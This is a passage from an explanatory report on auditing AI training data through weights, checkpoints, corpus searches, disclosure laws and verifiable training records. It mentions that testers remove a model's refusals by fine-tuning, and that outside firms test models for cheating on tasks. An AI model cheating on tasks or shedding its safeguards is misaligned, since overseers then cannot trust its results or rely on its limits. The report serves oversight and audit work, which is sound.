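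| Checkpoints and training logs | Tracing when the model changed, re-running part of training | Only as reliable as the records |
| The corpus | Searches, audits, measuring a filter's recall | Does not by itself show the effect on the model |

A tester who has the model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals and check which abilities remain. If a dangerous ability appears after a few steps, the developer may have suppressed it rather than kept the model from learning it. This is weak evidence at best, because some models trained on filtered data also learned the missing subject after very little fine-tuning.

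Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, show traces that later fade. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents from the first sixth of the stage kept only about 21% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training removed much less, and 89% of the average effect remained after the full official recipe of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Turning a model into an assistant therefore does little to hide what it trained on from someone who can measure its probabilities.

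An auditor needs access to the corpus to check a filter directly. The auditor can then search the remaining data and inspect a sample of what the filter removed, to estimate how often it missed unwanted documents or removed acceptable ones. To show how the filter changed the model, the auditor would still need an ablation that compares models trained with and without the filter. If the auditor also has the weights, influence functions can suggest which documents to examine first.

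### What developers disclose

Developers now disclose less about their training data. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI named the LAION datasets behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, while the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". An outsider can't learn from that description what the filter removed or how much it missed.

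Public weights can only partly make up for a private training corpus. For example, outsiders can fine-tune the open-weight model gpt-oss to test what information it retains about the biosecurity topics that OpenAI filtered. If they find dangerous information, however, they cannot tell whether it came from documents the filter missed or from a combination of harmless ones.

Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam is more detailed. It gives the size of the pretraining corpus, 23.8 trillion tokens, and has separate sections on how the company selected web pages, code and scientific documents. It also describes child-safety policies and tests by outside firms before release. The outside tests it names cover resistance to malicious instructions, cheating on tasks and cyber capabilities. These tests can show how Beam behaves, but they are not an audit of its corpus.

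Two laws now require some disclosure of training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and describe the measures taken to remove illegal content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Developers must state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they cleaned or modified the data and why.

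Neither law requires developers to report a filter's recall, its false positive rate or an ablation. The summaries could help an author decide whether to investigate a model, or reveal that a developer used a dataset with known problems. They are too general to show whether a particular document was present.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM. They could then check for the harmful capability directly instead of using a harmless proxy. A positive result would still not show that the training data contained CSAM, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately.

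### Training records that others can check

A developer could also let an inspector verify its account of training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes methods for this. In a simple version, the developer publishes hashes of its data files and random seed before training, which makes it hard to substitute other files later, and saves checkpoints during training. The inspector picks a stretch of training at random, repeats it from one checkpoint and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. The inspector can also test whether each checkpoint fits unusually well to the data reportedly used just before it was saved, since the effects of training on that data are strongest then.

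Banaei and colleagues showed that outsiders can repeat a full training stage when the developer publishes everything. They reconstructed the order of the data from the random seed, and a separate audit confirmed that this order matched the original except in the chunks they had replaced. But their model had only a billion parameters. For a frontier model, an inspector could probably afford to repeat only short stretches of training, and would need access to hardware like the developer's.

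Matching records would show that the developer used the files it listed, but not that those files were harmless. An inspector would still have to search the files, though the developer would not have to make them public. A child-protection organisation could check the corpus against its hash lists on the developer's computers, but this would find only images already on the lists.
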